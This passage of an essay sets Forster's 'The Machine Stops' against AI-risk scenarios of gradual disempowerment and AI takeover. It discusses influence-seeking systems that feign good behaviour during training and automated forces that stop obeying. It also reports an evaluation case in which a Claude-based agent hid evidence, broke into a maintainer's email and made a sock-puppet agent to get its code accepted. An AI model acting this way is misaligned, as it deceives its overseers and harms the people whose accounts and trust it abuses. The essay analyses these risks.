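Some people in the Machine's past did resist it, so habit and ignorance do not fully explain why nobody corrects it. Forster does not say what the Great Rebellion wanted or who defeated it, only that the losers' bones remain around the exits. While the Committee was still rising to prominence, it used the threat of Homelessness to stop pilots from racing west to keep pace with the sun. When the beds fail, the public demands the same punishment for the supposed saboteur.

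Homelessness requires very little policing, because the Committee only has to put someone outside, where they are supposed to die without the Machine's air. Kuno's capture requires no human guard either. The Mending Apparatus, which still works well at this stage, closes the gap he made in the tunnel and then captures him.

Kulveit and colleagues worry about automated force for a related reason. Governments have had to be careful with the population they recruit soldiers and police from, and even people without a vote could threaten to revolt as a last resort. AI surveillance might let a government predict unrest and stop it before it put pressure on anyone. It could also reduce crime, so many citizens might welcome it and only later discover that they could no longer protest effectively.

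The use of force in the story is therefore compatible with gradual disempowerment, which excludes a coordinated seizure of power by AI but not repression by governments. But it also makes it hard to tell from the story how passive comfort alone can make people. Vashti's generation grew up after a crushed rebellion and the killing of infants who seemed likely to become strong, so their passivity is weak evidence of how people without that history would behave.

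### Opposition and good advice

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios leave out this kind of behaviour. In Jedlička's view, the gradual disempowerment paper and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh contain only positive feedback, in which each harm makes the next more likely, and no negative feedback to slow the process. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička argues that people would interpret what was happening, form movements and countermovements, and perhaps resist AI simply because they felt it threatened their freedom. Jedlička expects the anticipation of very advanced AI to cause major social disruption, possibly before such AI exists.

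The criticism is partly right, because Kulveit and colleagues say much more about incentives than about political conflict. But they discuss negative feedback, including the "cultural antibodies" that societies slowly develop against new harms such as spam and social media addiction, and they propose laws and taxes to limit AI's influence. They doubt that these responses will be quick or strong enough. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect that events could take different courses, but these do not show that those courses would restore human control. A frightened public might, for example, support a government that promised safety through more automated surveillance.

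Forster is open to a different version of the criticism. His story includes opposition, but he leaves out the stage at which it might have succeeded. Readers learn that the rebels lost but not why, and the "invincible pressure" behind the Machine's growth sounds much like the technological determinism that Jedlička objects to. Even Kuno, after escaping to the surface, can offer no remedy except to keep telling people that he has seen the hills of Wessex.

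Another objection is that AI itself could supply the warnings. In the 2019 discussion of Christiano's post, Carl Shulman argued that a state of partial control would be unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as the manipulation of social media users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo such harms, they would go on to lose nearly all control. On this view, people with capable and honest AI advisers are unlikely to go through a long decline without acting.

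Shulman was responding to Christiano, who had written that people would most likely solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Christiano thought that in the most likely failures, AI systems would avoid obvious harms such as killing people, and the remaining problem would involve facts too complicated for people to understand. This scenario withstands Shulman's argument only if the advisers cannot or will not explain the problem, and an adviser that hid it would not be well aligned.

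The gradual disempowerment paper suggests a stronger answer to Shulman. Kulveit and colleagues treat coordinating to stop the process as harder than noticing it. An adviser could truthfully tell a company's directors that automation was weakening human influence everywhere, and also that their own company would fail if it alone held back. Advisers might still make agreement between rivals easier, and the paper proposes AI delegates to represent people's interests, along with better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining. Shulman's objection is therefore stronger against the parts of the argument that depend on ignorance than against those that depend on competition.

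People also have to want the advice. Kuno gives his mother an accurate warning and says he knows the signs, but he doesn't tell her what they are. She laughs, and when she repeats the warning to a friend, the friend can't make sense of it. Sharma and colleagues found that users highly approved of conversations with distorting potential, which suggests that an adviser that contradicts its users may be less popular than one that agrees with them.

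Public resistance to AI was easy to find in late 2026. In September, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and the Los Angeles moratorium covers all students. In November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued five AI developers under California's laws on unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Later that month, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in the Prime Minister's Office statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

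These events are evidence that the public, unlike Vashti's, does not accept everything quietly. The school bans are the most concrete, and they may help students acquire skills they would otherwise lack, but they do not affect how employers or governments use AI. The lawsuit has not yet won anything, and Burnham's statement proposes an agreement. Christiano also predicted popular resistance, so resistance alone cannot settle the disagreement with Jedlička. A better test would be whether it changes the metrics that Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as how many major decisions companies leave to AI.

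## How each account ends

The Machine takes years to decay, but the last stage seems to take only hours. Christiano's account can also end quickly. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, the systems people depend on could keep running long after people have lost all influence over them.

### The collapse of the Machine

Forster dates the collapse of humanity from the day the beds fail to appear around the world, in Sumatra, Wessex, Courland and Brazil. Everyone loses the same thing at once, so no region can help another. The Mending Apparatus isn't working, so the failures accumulate. Rumours spread that euthanasia no longer works and that pain has returned. The air turns foul and so dim that Vashti can scarcely see across her room. It later improves but never fully recovers.

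Some people try to respond. They talk of "measures" and a "provisional dictatorship", and the inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to learn how the central power station in France works. Forster does not explain why the job goes to people so far away. Their lessons would presumably reach them through the Machine, and they would need its air-ships to get to France. Most people spend their strength praying to their copies of the Book.

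Then the communication system fails all over the world "without the slightest warning", though the music and the bath water have been getting worse for a long time. Vashti is giving a lecture and is displeased when nobody applauds. The hum that has surrounded her since birth also stops, and the silence kills many thousands of people outright.

Vashti presses the button for her door, which opens because it has a simple hinge that does not depend on the power station. She thinks the Machine is working again. But the door only lets her out on to a platform where people are fighting around electric bells, trying to call trains that cannot come. The working door is little use to her because the air, light and transport beyond it all come from the Machine. She shuts it and waits. When she accidentally opens it again, the people outside have stopped fighting and are dying by the hundred in the dark.

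### Correlated automation failure

Forster's cities die together because they share a power station and a repair system. Suppose, for illustration, that a city relies on ten systems and that each fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01^10, or 10^-20, which in practice means never. But if the loss of a common power supply stops all ten on one day in 1,000, the city should expect a joint failure about once every three years. Each system could still fail on only 1% of days, so engineers who studied the systems one at a time would see nothing unusual.

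Failures can also spread from one system to the next. If the first system fails on 1% of days and each failure has a 50% chance of bringing down the next system in line, all ten fail on about one day in 51,000. That is still far more often than if the systems failed independently.

Christiano mainly describes this spreading kind of failure. It would probably begin when society was already vulnerable, during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail, and the disruption would expose others to conditions unlike those in their training, so they would fail too. Frightened people would make further mistakes. Christiano doubts that unaided humans could withstand this without a large and expensive effort beforehand to rely less on fragile machines.

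So far this resembles an ordinary industrial accident on a very large scale. Christiano's version differs because some of the systems would have a reason to let the crisis happen or make it worse.

### Influence-seeking systems

In a later comment on the post, Christiano gives an example of how training could favour such a system. Suppose its goal is to have paperclips in the very long run. It could work out that scoring well now will help it get paperclips later, so it scores well, and training keeps it. Many different goals would lead to the same behaviour, whereas the goal the developers intended is a much narrower target.

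Christiano also finds some reassurance in the fact that training changes systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending. But if it still understood the goal imperfectly once it could gain by pretending, seeking influence a little more could raise its score as much as understanding the goal a little better. Choosing systems that seem well behaved would not help much, because seeming well behaved would then be the best way to gain influence.

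In the comments, Jan Kulveit, later the first author of the gradual disempowerment paper, suggested another reason for cautious optimism. Influence-seeking may take more computation than simply doing the task, so training that penalised computation might suppress some of it. Kulveit did not know whether this would keep working as systems grew.

Richard Ngo, another commenter, questioned why such systems would want a catastrophe. Those with the most influence also have the most to lose, so they might police one another. Ngo compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at once. Humanity might not survive that, but there is little reason to expect it. Wei Dai replied by citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without needing a strong agreement among themselves. AI systems might also act because they expected people to take their influence back.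 Ngo thought coordination would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Ngo later reread the post, found it too vague about what the failing systems would do, and considered the scenario less likely.

Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a more recent and specific case, which Christiano described that November at the Hinton Lectures, a Toronto series organised by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the code's maintainer blocked it, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, broke into the maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as a user and supported the request. The agent deceived someone to finish an assigned task, not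 to gain lasting influence, but a system that sought lasting influence could use the same methods.

### What is left running

After Christiano's crash, the influence-seeking systems remain and are probably too sophisticated for people to remove. People could also lose control without a crash. Military leaders might give an order and find that their automated forces don't obey it, and that the forces they send to restore control don't obey either.

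Forster's Machine stops. Kuno says it proceeds towards a goal, and frightened people pass on rumours that it is growing new "nerve-centres", but nothing in the story establishes that it has aims of its own. It gains nothing from the disaster and does not outlast the people inside it. This is the largest difference between the story and the second half of Christiano's post, and it makes its ending a poor picture of a takeover.

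The story's ending fits gradual disempowerment even less well. Kulveit and colleagues argue that past societies collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, because they could not function without people. This limit was often loose. In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in August 2025, the paper's co-author David Duvenaud pointed to North Korea, whose people would have changed their government long ago if they had much say in it. But even such a government needs people who are fit to work and fight. If AI did the work and the fighting, a state or an economy could fail its people completely and still keep running.

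The paper compares people with cattle in an industrial farm, which can be efficient and profitable while the animals in it live badly. This comparison fits the outcome it describes better than Forster's cells do, because the residents' comfort in the cells is a fairly good guide to the state of the Machine. Their bath water stinks when the Machine falters, and they die when it stops.

Duvenaud describes how a farm of this kind might come to seem wasteful. People might argue that the resources used to keep one "legacy human" could support millions of simulated beings with a better moral claim to them. Winning that argument about the best use of land and energy would be enough, without any hatred of people or lawbreaking, in a society where most humans no longer have much influence over the result.

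All this assumes that AI systems could run an economy without human help. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the technology writer Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI could sustain itself and keep growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this ability is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks AI may never have it. They discuss the limits of humanoid robots and the unwritten knowledge of skilled workers. If Lee is right, an AI economy that let everyone die would soon stop, much as the Machine does. That would give the system a reason to keep some people alive, though perhaps only the few thousand whose skills it could not replace.

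### Survivors and the chance of recovery

Kuno dies believing that people will recover. He tells his mother, Vashti, that he has seen people on the surface, spoken to them and loved them, and that they are hiding in the mist and the ferns until the underground civilization stops. When he first described his escape, he mentioned only the woman who came to help him, but said that Vashti would never know part of the story. He now calls the survivors "the Homeless", which suggests that some of the people the Committee expelled lived. Vashti had once conceded that a few rebels crawled away from the exits, but assumed they died.

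The Homeless in Forster's story survive because they can live without the Machine and it does not pursue them once it has stopped. Neither condition is likely to hold in the AI accounts. Christiano's influence-seeking systems would still be running, and Kulveit and colleagues expect automated companies to compete with people for the land and energy that people need to live. There may also be no safe place outside. According to Wells's *Driverless* (2026), Christiano told the Toronto audience that many people might die soon after a takeover if humanity could not maintain a habitable environment.

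Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible". To reverse it, people would need money, useful labour or political power, which are the things they would have lost. Christiano instead wrote, in a later clarification that a commenter quoted under the 2019 post, that misaligned power-seeking is "the main way the problem is locked in". The disagreement matters because if AI systems still obeyed their owners and did not seek power, a determined enough majority of those owners might be able to undo a slow decline. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that competition could stop the owners from acting together, and that most people might not be owners.

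Forster's ending is more hopeful, but he leaves open whether recovery would last. Vashti fears that some fool will restart the Machine, while Kuno is sure that humanity has learnt its lesson. The people who learnt most about dependence on the Machine are dying around them. The survivors know it mainly as something that expelled or hunted them, and that experience may not teach them to refuse its comforts.

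### Whether a slow decline can last

Carl Shulman objected that a state of partial control would not last, but he allowed for one mixed outcome, in which some countries lose control to their own AI systems and others do not. For instance, AI might control the United States and China while people still controlled Japan's automated army, and the two kinds of country might then coexist.

Christiano had conceded much of the objection earlier in the exchange. He called the first half of the post misleading in one respect, because the slow phase could look very brief to an outside observer. If a civilization had enclosed the sun to capture its energy by 2050, he wrote, it was unclear whether anyone would care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He agreed that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps after about a year. He had written about the slow phase because it was the last time people could have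 done something.

Duvenaud also expects the decline to end abruptly. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud said that people would most likely lose influence gradually until much of the military was automated or they had lost touch with the institutions of the state. A faster loss of power, such as a coup, would probably follow. The paper's point, Duvenaud explained, was that people could end up in a similar position even without this last step.

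Politics would be one cause of instability. If most citizens lived on state payments, a group would get richer mainly by campaigning for a larger share. These campaigns would put governments under constant pressure and give them a motive to weaken their citizens' power. Governments might also forbid AI systems from helping people organise against them, which would leave citizens with less capable advisers than the state. This partly answers Shulman, who assumed that people could freely use aligned AI to recover control.

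Neither Duvenaud's account of this sequence nor the paper's argument depends on a particular date. The summary of Wiblin's interview puts Duvenaud's probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%.

Christiano now expects events to move much faster. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In Toronto that November, according to Field, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Wells reports that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip"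 if development continued as fast as possible, and that he hoped governments would slow it down.

In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said the risk of takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) within a year if nobody slowed down. In 2019 he had thought that people would most likely avoid catastrophe.

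A takeover within three years would leave little time for the slower of the two failures described in Christiano's 2019 post. He allowed for this, writing that with fast enough progress the same problems would arise inside an AI lab instead of across the world. People could then lose control before employers had replaced most workers or a generation had stopped learning, and labour's share of income might hardly have changed.
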